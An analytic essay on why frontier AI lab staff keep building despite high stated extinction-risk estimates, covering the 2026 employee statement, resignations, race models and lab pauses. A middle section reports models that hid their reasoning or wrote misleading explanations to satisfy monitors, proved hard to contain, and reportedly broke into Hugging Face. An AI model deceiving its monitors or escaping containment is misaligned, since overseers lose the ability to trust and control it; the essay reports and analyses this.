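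The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

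The employees' open letter did not mention extinction either. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this was deliberate, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. A signature is therefore a poor guide to anyone's risk estimate, and the comments that signatories added vary. One OpenAI employee opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" alongside superintelligent AI. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, wrote that no company was willing to stop alone, so "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

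Signatures by company are more informative. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list saved on the first day. Of its 1,134 signatures, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A little later that day, Andrew Trask compared each company's total with its number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees |
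|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The true share at DeepMind is probably lower, since some of the 199 work elsewhere in Google. About 96% of the employees at these three companies had not signed by that evening. Some may not have heard of the statement, while others may have distrusted the government or seen no danger. thezvi notes that Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

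Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign the statement as OpenAI's. A larger share of them may be worried, but signing was also easy at a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed, as did several of Amodei's co-founders. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

The signatories asked for something close to what Cora, who builds only because a rival would if she didn't, needs in order to stop. Ada and Ben would have little use for a way to stop, but either might still sign, because supporting the option requires no sacrifice today. The statement is moderate evidence that Cora's reasoning is common among the people who signed, and much weaker evidence about everyone else.

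### A resignation and the replies to it

Jacob Coxon, one of the July signatories, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, dates his announcement to Monday 7 September, while PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) dates it to that Tuesday.

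Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. On his account, many people at OpenAI either resemble Ada or have never thought hard about the risk, while many at Anthropic resemble Cora. This is one person's impression, though he is among the few who have worked at both companies.

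He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners in the future (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That is a good reason to leave for someone who reasons like Cora. She builds only as long as she expects her lab to be safer than the rival, and a race that makes every lab cut corners may shrink that difference.

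Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% in the same post, which Newport reproduces in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

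Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, posted a longer reply in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that many staff desperately wanted to slow down.

If Marks is right about seniority, the earlier arithmetic relied on a false assumption that worried people are less likely to be promoted. Senior employees may be more worried because they see more of the unreleased models. They may also have joined when only people who took AGI seriously wanted such a job, and many of those people also took its dangers seriously. Marks gave no figures, however, and a safety researcher probably knows the senior people who care about safety better than those who don't.

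Coxon's post reached more than 100 million views within days. A similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million. Lichtenberg attributes part of the difference to public anger about data centres, and part to an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the size of the post's audience doesn't show whether its claims are true.

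At the end of September the nonprofit Palisade Research released videos in which current and former staff of OpenAI and DeepMind described their fears. Nanda called his own estimate of at least 10% "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

### Doubts about models that already exist

By November, staff were worried about systems they had already built. Mills's sources said many employees doubted that the strongest ones could be released safely, because in internal tests the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain. The sources said some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

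Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

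Marks wrote that concern rises with seniority, but several of Mills's sources thought executives had become out of touch with the risks. Marks may have meant senior researchers rather than executives. The staff may also be judging executives by their decisions. An engineer who wants training to stop may see little difference between a chief executive who puts the risk at 25% but continues and one who sees no risk.

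### Why worried people keep building

If these estimates are sincere and refer to catastrophe, someone who puts the risk at 10% and builds without considering what rivals would do must regard catastrophe as less than nine times as bad as success is good. At 20% it is less than four times, and at 25% less than three. So these builders either accept ratios like Ben's or compare their own lab with a more dangerous one, as Cora does. Their reason for starting to build was not that they thought the risk was negligible.

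Marks's explanation supports both possibilities. He says developers continue because of commercial incentives, which increase what they gain from success, and because they believe they are racing less responsible companies. The belief about rivals appears in nearly every insider's account, including Coxon's description of Anthropic and Gao's comment on the July statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

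Newport, a computer scientist with no formal ties to Silicon Valley, guesses that many people at these companies have another motive, an almost religious belief that superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. A person who expects AI to heal the world has an enormous amount to gain, so this would be Ben's route, with hope rather than indifference to death lowering the ratio. This explanation fits some of Musk's remarks better than it fits employees who are asking for a way to slow down.

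The belief that rivals will go ahead anyway may be mistaken. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem" and that anyone doing something very dangerous should just slow down. Coxon, too, sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. Cora builds because she thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to go ahead. If the true figure were 40%, she should accept a risk of at most about 15%. Her own lab's risk is 20%, so she would be wrong to build even though she had judged the danger of AI correctly.

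If lab leaders and staff are sincere in what they report, selection at these labs depends less on low risk estimates than on risk tolerance and beliefs about what rivals will do. An outsider looking for the builders' mistake would look at how they judge both their competitors and their models. But people have questioned these reports in several ways.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company that tells investors its product could end the world is also telling them that the product is powerful. In Axios' *AI's doom or boom* (2024), the editor Scott Rosenberg called the belief that AI is gigantically powerful "probably true" but also self-serving, because it puts the believers' own work at the centre of the universe. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and some readers took it for calculated "fear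 marketing". If they were right, the builders' true estimates of the danger could be as low as Ada's.

If these warnings were marketing, they should come from people with something to sell, make their own company look good, and increase as more money is at stake. Coxon had little to sell. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and although he still owned equity in OpenAI, he had just accused that company of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence does little to make the company look good, though it might make it seem honest.

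Commercial pressure seems to favour reassurance about AI at least as often as fear. Altman wrote about the threat to humanity's existence before OpenAI was founded, but in late 2023, when the company was famous, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". Nvidia would benefit from hype about AI as much as any lab, yet Huang says he isn't worried.

Another version of the theory is that labs want to frighten governments into rules that would keep out smaller competitors. This does not fit OpenAI well, since it signed a letter in July defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The theory fits Anthropic better, as it did not sign. Amodei called instead for a crackdown on the industrial-scale copying of models through their outputs, although he said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

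David Krueger told the Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that concerns about AI's danger are a corporate PR stunt was "demonstrably false", since researchers had raised them decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products (transcript at openparliament.ca). The companies didn't invent the concern, but a company can still use an old and sincere worry to sell something. Even so, marketing explains the chief executives' statements better than those of staff who embarrass their employers.

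Anthropic plans to warn investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this does not help to show whether people at the company worry about those risks. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Whether people feel the numbers they give

Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some people who talk about extinction do not quite believe what they say. A researcher might say "10%" because colleagues do, without picturing what it means. If so, the stated number would have little influence on what the researcher does. Someone might say 20% but act as though the risk were 1%, so labs could still be selecting for people who believe the risk is low, even if those people state high estimates.

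Coxon's description of OpenAI comes close to this. Carlsmith described a related problem in an essay on joining Anthropic. He recalled a dinner with people who fund global health programmes, where everyone seemed to feel the weight of deciding which children would live. He wrote that work on very broad risks makes it "easy to lose emotional contact with the stakes". In Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, one interviewee smiles about the danger and says nothing can be done about it. Such a fatalist may fully believe the number without letting it affect any decision.

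Some people have acted on their fears. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Leike and Sharma gave up their jobs. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, commented that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now "kind of" wished it were harder. This suggests that he feels the worry and isn't only repeating a number.

Staying in the job doesn't show that a person feels nothing, because Cora also stays. A better test would be whether people stop building when their reasons for building no longer apply. If rivals credibly agreed to stop, a lab leader who felt a 20% risk and had been building only because of those rivals would stop too, while one who had only recited the figure would look for a new reason to continue.

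### Whether those who speak are typical

Most of the employees who gave their names work on safety. In the small survey by Field described earlier, safety researchers were far more worried than academics and other people in industry, so their alarm is unsurprising. If these employees are unusual within their companies, a random sample of lab staff would be much less worried. The July signatures cannot rule this out. If one in ten people at Anthropic were as worried as Hubinger, that would be about 557 people, roughly as many as signed on the first day, and the other 5,000 could all be untroubled.

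Silence is also hard to interpret, because staff may be worried but reluctant to speak. On the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some saw a risk in speaking publicly. Staff in the Palisade videos said that labs celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Frightened employees in product teams may say less in public than equally frightened safety researchers, whose job is to discuss danger.

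Sampling is less of a problem for lab leaders, because only a handful of people run frontier labs, and Amodei, Musk and Altman have all spoken for themselves. But leaders also have the most to gain from how investors and governments see their companies, so their statements are the most likely to be suspected of being marketing. Individual staff members are more credible but less representative, and they have less control over what their companies do.

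### Whether 10% is a low estimate

Some informed outsiders find 10% optimistic. Commenting on the July statement, Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a "2–20% chance or a 90%+ chance of destroying civilization". He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI any time soon with present methods would be "a death sentence". Hubinger could be among the most worried people at a lab and still be optimistic compared with others who have studied the danger closely.

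If so, people inside the labs who know the arguments for catastrophe well should give lower estimates than equally informed people outside. Soares and Hubinger fit this pattern, though they answered different questions. Soares assumes that someone builds superintelligence with present methods, while Hubinger's figure allows for nobody doing so within the decade. Soares also runs an institute that warns about AI, a job that attracts people with very high estimates. Newport, also an outsider, doesn't believe that agents based on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own.

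Labs may be losing people with both the lowest and the highest estimates of the risk from AGI. People who don't expect AGI have little reason to join a company that exists to build it, and those who think it would almost certainly kill everyone have a strong reason to stay away. Suppose nine informed people estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 60% and 90%. The people with the two lowest estimates don't join because they don't expect AGI, and those with the two highest don't join because they fear it. The median of the remaining five estimates is 10%, the same as the median of all nine. Comparing the medians would therefore show no selection, even though the lab would be missing the two people most likely to object to a dangerous project.

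## Whether safety-motivated entrants weaken the effect

The labs may lack the people who fear AI most, but they employ many who fear it a great deal, and people worried about AI founded several of the labs. These people could offset the tilt towards optimists and risk-takers if they make the labs more cautious. To offset it, they have to change either which companies build AI or how carefully those companies build it.

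### Adding, replacing and restraining

In the example of the unilateralist's curse, five developers each had a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead with a harmful project, which made it 58% likely that at least one would. Suppose a group of worried researchers is considering starting its own lab, which would judge danger well enough to make this mistake only 2% of the time.

| What the worried researchers do | Chance that at least one developer wrongly goes ahead |
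|---|---|
| Stay out | 58% |
| Add a sixth developer | 59% |
| Replace one of the five | 51% |
| Add a sixth and persuade the other five down to 10% | 42% |

If five companies are developing frontier AI, adding a sixth slightly raises the danger, however careful it is, because its restraint doesn't stop the other five. It lowers the danger only if it takes a less careful developer's place, perhaps by winning the staff and money that developer needed, or changes how the others behave.

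Nearly all of the improvement in the last row comes from persuasion. A regulator who brought the five developers down to 10% without building anything would cut the chance to 41%, one point lower than with the new lab. Founders who hope to influence their rivals therefore have to explain why they need a lab to do it. They may have a good answer, since engineers might copy a competitor's working method sooner than take an outsider's advice. To break even, they need only lower the others' chance of a mistake from 16% to 15.7%. But competition can easily have the opposite effect. If the newcomer makes the other five hurry and raises each one's chance of a mistake to 20%, the total rises to 68%.

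### The entrant's own calculation

A founder may expect one developer to matter far more than the rest, namely whichever first builds a system capable of taking control. Let p be the risk of catastrophe if the founder's lab is that developer, q the risk if a rival is, and d the probability that it is the founder's lab. The new lab also adds competition, which raises the rivals' risk by a. If the founder stays out, the risk is q. If the founder enters, it is

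dp + (1 − d)(q + a),

so entry makes the world safer only if

d(q − p) > (1 − d)a.

The left side is the benefit of a safer developer getting there first, and the right side is the harm from making the rivals less careful. If p is 20%, q is 25% and d is 30%, the benefit is 1.5 percentage points, and entry helps only if a is below about 2.1 points. Entry lowers the overall risk from 25% to 24.2% if a is 1 point, but raises it to 26.3% if a is 4 points.

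Cora's earlier calculation assumed that her lab completely replaced the rival, so d was 100% and a didn't matter. Real founders can't assume that, and they can't observe any of the four numbers. They are also likely to underestimate p, as Van den Steen's model of overconfidence predicts. If p in the example were actually 24% instead of 20%, entry would help only if a were below about 0.4 points.

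Under this calculation, a careful lab also has a reason to race. A lab with a 5% chance of being first can justify raising its rivals' risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, while one with a 60% chance can justify 7.5 points. A founder can therefore strengthen the case for the lab existing by building more capable models. But a lab near the front probably alarms its rivals more than one far behind, so the risk it adds is likely to rise along with its chance of being first.

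If the new lab's example makes rivals more careful, *a* is negative, and entry helps even if the new lab is no safer than its rivals.

### Why another team can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how an extra competitor could make the others less careful. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster.

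A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. By lowering its safety s by a tiny amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, and with n equal teams the chance of that is 1/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

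s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. A newcomer leaves the gain unchanged but lowers the cost, because each team becomes less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts.

With µ at 4 and maximum enmity, four teams would take every precaution. The table shows how the chance of disaster changes with five or six teams, and with what the teams know.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
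|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| Six teams, e = 1 | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| Six teams, e = 0.8 | 17% | 31% | 44% |

The last row shows how a safety-motivated team could help. If its arrival lowers enmity from 1 to 0.8, the race is slightly safer with six teams than with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims as ways to reduce enmity. The frontier labs' history is unpromising, since several founders started their labs because they distrusted an existing one.

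Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk in every row of the table. A lab that publishes a model's abilities to warn the public also tells its rivals how far behind they are, which could lead them to take fewer precautions.

More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams skimp most on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. With µ at 1, which makes skimping on safety matter much more relative to capability, the same change raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%.

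The model assumes that all teams have the same values, so it doesn't cover a team that cares more about safety than the rest. Such a team would refuse to skimp on precautions and could win only if its skill made up for the lost speed.

### Anthropic's case for existing

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that a major reason the company exists is its belief that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". Anthropic argues that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how methods behave as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who work with such models will be able to produce compelling evidence of it.

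The essay acknowledges that this creates a "difficult trade-off". Safety research might speed up dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying outdated systems. As an example of restraint, Anthropic says it trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for research, but did not release it until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

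Another passage from Anthropic, quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, adds the belief that others will build powerful AI anyway. The company calls its position "a calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to less careful developers. In the entrant's calculation, this is the claim that p is lower than q. The argument about safety research is partly a claim that a is negative, because what Anthropic learns could make other labs safer too.

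Anthropic also said that if making AI safe turned out to be essentially impossible, its role would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. If the problem were almost that hard, it might work on safety research and on halting AI progress in the meantime. It said it should act as though either scenario might be true until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

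Part of this case has held up well. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios, this prompted a US administration that had resisted regulation to act as the industry's gatekeeper. An outside critic could have predicted such a model but couldn't have demonstrated it. Every competitor also learned from the disclosure what the next generation of models could do.

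In his note *Anthropic*, Matuschak finds the 2023 essay unpersuasive because it barely discusses incentives. He argues that the founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, and that a claim that they would resist them needs a much longer defence. He also asks why other labs would pay any attention to Anthropic's safety work. The first objection concerns how hard Anthropic would compete and the second how much its rivals would learn from it, the two factors that determine *a*.

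The founders' earlier careers give some support to the worry about speed. According to the essay, several of them showed in 2019 that AI improves predictably with larger models and more training data, then led the effort to train GPT-3 at OpenAI. The essay includes this history to explain why they expected rapid progress, but their work also contributed to that progress.

*Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* raises two further objections. The first is that so few labs are trying to build AGI that each additional one probably makes the goal seem more real to other companies and countries, which then fear missing out. A credible retreat by Anthropic would probably improve matters, depending on how the company went about it. The second is that danger remains if a careful lab builds AGI first and its AI works but doesn't stop the runner-up from building another.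 If the winner's AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and the runner-up's carries 25%, the combined risk is 40%. The entrant's calculation counts only the first system, so it would overstate the benefit of winning.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives the best defence of Anthropic from someone who shares its critics' fears. Carlsmith, who took a job helping to design Claude's character, accepts that Anthropic intensifies the race and might play an important part in human extinction, but he thinks its existence is probably good on balance. Frontier companies are unusually well placed to set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

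This is the right comparison, since the other labs would still exist. It is also a judgment about a world nobody can observe, and Carlsmith says he is less sure of it than he would like.

### Which worried people join

A potential entrant has to guess how much a new lab would speed up its rivals. Suppose worried people agree on the other numbers in the example, but their guesses for a are spread evenly between 0 and 6 points. The 36% or so who guess below 2.1 points will think a new lab helps, and their average guess will be about 1 point. If the true figure is 3 points, the middle of the range, their lab will raise the overall risk from 25% to 25.6%. The people who start it may fear AI as much as those who stayed out, and their only motive may be to make it safer.

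The same selection can occur among people who already worry about AI. Those who join tend to be hopeful about something, such as the odds of solving alignment, the good they can do from inside, or how little they will add to competition. They also have to be willing to take part in work they think could kill everyone. Someone who refuses such work on principle will stay out even if the expected benefits of joining outweigh the harms.

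Carlsmith fits this description. He gives a double-digit probability to AI destroying humanity's future and believes no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. But he considers the best available plan more promising than some of its prominent critics do, and thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. A philosopher who was equally worried but didn't hold those two opinions would have had much less reason to apply there.

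Even so, Carlsmith doesn't treat his opinion of the company as decisive. He knows people who do good safety work at organisations he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall, and he considers them right to work there. This reasoning is sound for one person whose work makes a harmful company less harmful, but if many people follow it, the company gains talent and respectability from people who would prefer it not to exist. Carlsmith lists two related objections, that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety field's talent and that his arrival might signal more approval than he feels. He published his reservations to limit that false impression, and accepts that he is adding to the concentration of talent.

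Before starting, he had the impression that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical member of Anthropic's staff or leadership. If he was right, even a lab that worried people founded for the sake of safety had shifted somewhat towards less worried people. Growth could explain this, because a company that needs thousands of engineers can't hire only from the small group of people who fear extinction.

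Working at a frontier lab may also change people who join because they are worried about safety. Carlsmith plans to stay in touch with critics and remain financially able to leave, but he accepted shares in the company. One reader objected that a person who helps assess whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest is real, since a decision to drop out of the race could cost employees a lot of money. He weighed this against what he could donate and his own security and freedom, and decided to keep the shares for now. Another Anthropic employee said that equity hardly affected their judgment and that friends, status and a stable job biased them more. If that is true of others, giving up shares would remove only a small part of the bias.

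### What would make them stop

A cautious lab restrains neither itself nor others unless it will stop when the danger is high enough. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave his own view of when to stop in an interview that a reader quoted in reply to Carlsmith. He said he would want no part of an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend mainly on what a pause could achieve. He would favour pausing if an announcement by Anthropic might lead governments or rivals to act, but might not if people would only laugh and carry on racing.

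This applies Cora's reasoning to a company that has already entered. Evidence of danger would stop it only if the evidence was overwhelming or others were likely to stop too. Karnofsky stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic, but in February 2026 the company gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July of that year, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that it used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule that staff must immediately pause the training or test if monitoring software raises an alert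 and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, ten days after Fortune reported the pause, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group that monitors OpenAI's obligations to the public. According to Nolan, OpenAI told reporters that the model it began training that day was significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Anthropic also paused some training while it investigated its own incidents, and was reportedly working on stronger models at the same time.

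These pauses show that a leading lab can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals, which people who share Cora's reasoning often say is impossible. They don't show that it would stop for long, because a two-week pause sets a lab back much less than a six-month one, and OpenAI resumed as soon as it was satisfied with its own repairs.

It is also unclear whether worried staff caused the pauses. OpenAI acted only after its models had got out. Before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Not For Private Gain, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' reasoning wasn't running on the tests. Safety staff may have shaped the response to the attack, but having them at the company did not prevent it.

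### Asking for limits while competing

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. By the end of July, Sam Altman had told reporters that he had talked to the White House about the need to slow down. He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July statement.

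OpenAI announced its support a few weeks after Anthropic did, but the attack on Hugging Face took place between the two announcements. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", which suggests that it did more to persuade him than Anthropic's example had.

Accepting rules that governments are already considering is a harder test than supporting a future agreement. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, as saying that technology companies have long promised one thing in public while paying lobbyists to pursue the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

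The companies' own rules have become looser in several respects. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay about Anthropic's scaling policy, traces the change through successive versions. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with thresholds that depend more on judgment. SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week, and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic removed its promise to pause in the same month it raised $30 billion. It replaced the promise with safety goals that it calls ambitious but not binding, regular risk reports and, in some cases, reviews by outside experts. The timing doesn't prove that investors wanted the change, but it is what Matuschak's argument about incentives would predict.

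OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop developing a model once it reaches a critical level of ability in certain dangerous fields. Not For Private Gain points out that the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 and can face penalties for breaking, omits this rule. The older framework is still in force, and OpenAI paused some work when Astra approached the critical level in hacking. But OpenAI had not updated that framework for 17 months, and it contained no safeguards for a model that dangerous, so staff had to devise them at short notice.

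### A worried expert on OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In September 2026 he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) also describes him as a director of the company, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

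Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behavior they can verify.

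Christiano's position lets him try to restrain an existing developer without adding another to the field. His committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. These are among the few documented cases in which people with a duty to put safety first slowed a frontier lab, though the committee hasn't explained what its concerns were or how long the delays lasted.

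The committee's influence is limited. One reader replied to Christiano that most of the danger comes from training models and using them inside the company, before anyone considers a release. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the company. One lab can also do little alone. In the earlier example, if Christiano helped lower OpenAI's chance of a harmful mistake from 16% to 10% and the other four labs stayed at 16%, the chance that at least one lab would make such a mistake would fall from 58% to 55%.

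The attorneys general of California and Delaware deserve part of the credit for Christiano's seat. When they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025, they required it to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano filled that place a few weeks before the deadline. OpenAI could have chosen somebody less worried about AI risk, so the choice still counts in its favour.

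Christiano's appointment also illustrates selection among people who worry about AI risk. One commenter recalled that for years the safety field had two main thinkers, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought alignment extremely hard, and Christiano, who thought there was a reasonable chance of aligning systems much like existing ones. Others objected that Christiano had never set out to reassure the public, and pointed to an old essay in which he called himself extremely unhappy with a significant risk of trouble. Both sides may be right, since he is alarmed by most people's standards but more hopeful than Yudkowsky. It is hard to imagine Yudkowsky being offered such a post or accepting it.

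Some people regard such moves as a loss. A critic who replied to Christiano's statement resigned from Constellation, an AI safety centre, and argued that the most important lesson of the past decade is how thoroughly AI companies have captured the safety movement. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to influence powerful institutions from inside while others stay independent. That division of labour works only if enough respected people remain outside, and each appointment like Christiano's reduces their number.

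### What the entrants can take credit for

Safety-motivated entrants can most plausibly claim credit for research that other labs adopted. At OpenAI, Christiano contributed foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Rival labs adopted the method, so a safety researcher at one lab influenced how others train their models. But it also made the models more useful and easier to sell. Anthropic acknowledges a long-running debate over whether this work was really safety research, and argues that it was. The work could have made each model safer while adding to the total danger by making the AI race more profitable.

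Credit for the spread of safety policies is harder to assign. Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. Imitation would explain that order, but the British government had also asked the labs for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. If Anthropic's policy influenced the other labs, its later retreat may have influenced them too. OpenAI published its narrower framework three months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, although OpenAI cited new laws as the reason.

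Safety-motivated entrants deserve less credit for the pauses of 2026, which followed security failures, and for the committee's formal powers, which the attorneys general secured. They may have made both more effective, since a lab without people who understood the danger might have repaired its test environment in a day and resumed work. No one outside OpenAI can tell how much difference the entrants made.

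There is no good evidence that safety-motivated entrants have slowed the race as a whole. Each new Anthropic model visibly adds to the competition, while any restraint the company has inspired elsewhere is hard to distinguish from the effects of accidents, new laws and public pressure. It would be much better evidence if one lab voluntarily took a burdensome precaution and its rivals copied it before an accident or a law forced them to. A long pause would be the most convincing example, but no frontier lab, including Anthropic, has tried one.

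## How far to discount the judgment of people who chose to build

An outsider who discounts only the builders' judgment would end up relying on another unrepresentative group, because most other people who speak about AI risk also chose their subject. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to spend a career studying it. Many academic critics doubt that AGI is near, and would probably work on something else if they expected it within five years.

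### The same calculation in reverse

In the log-odds example, where the evidence supports a 10% risk, builders drawn from the more optimistic half typically say about 5%. If the more worried half works on AI risk, their average is 0.8 standard deviations above the centre, at a log-odds of −2.2 + 0.8 = −1.4, or a risk of about 20%. If only the most worried tenth does, the average is 1.75 standard deviations above the centre, or a risk of about 39%.

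The most optimistic tenth of informed people typically say 1.9%, and the most pessimistic tenth typically say 39%. A public debate between these two groups would show that gap even if nobody in it had read the evidence with any bias, and it would leave out the 80% of informed people in between.

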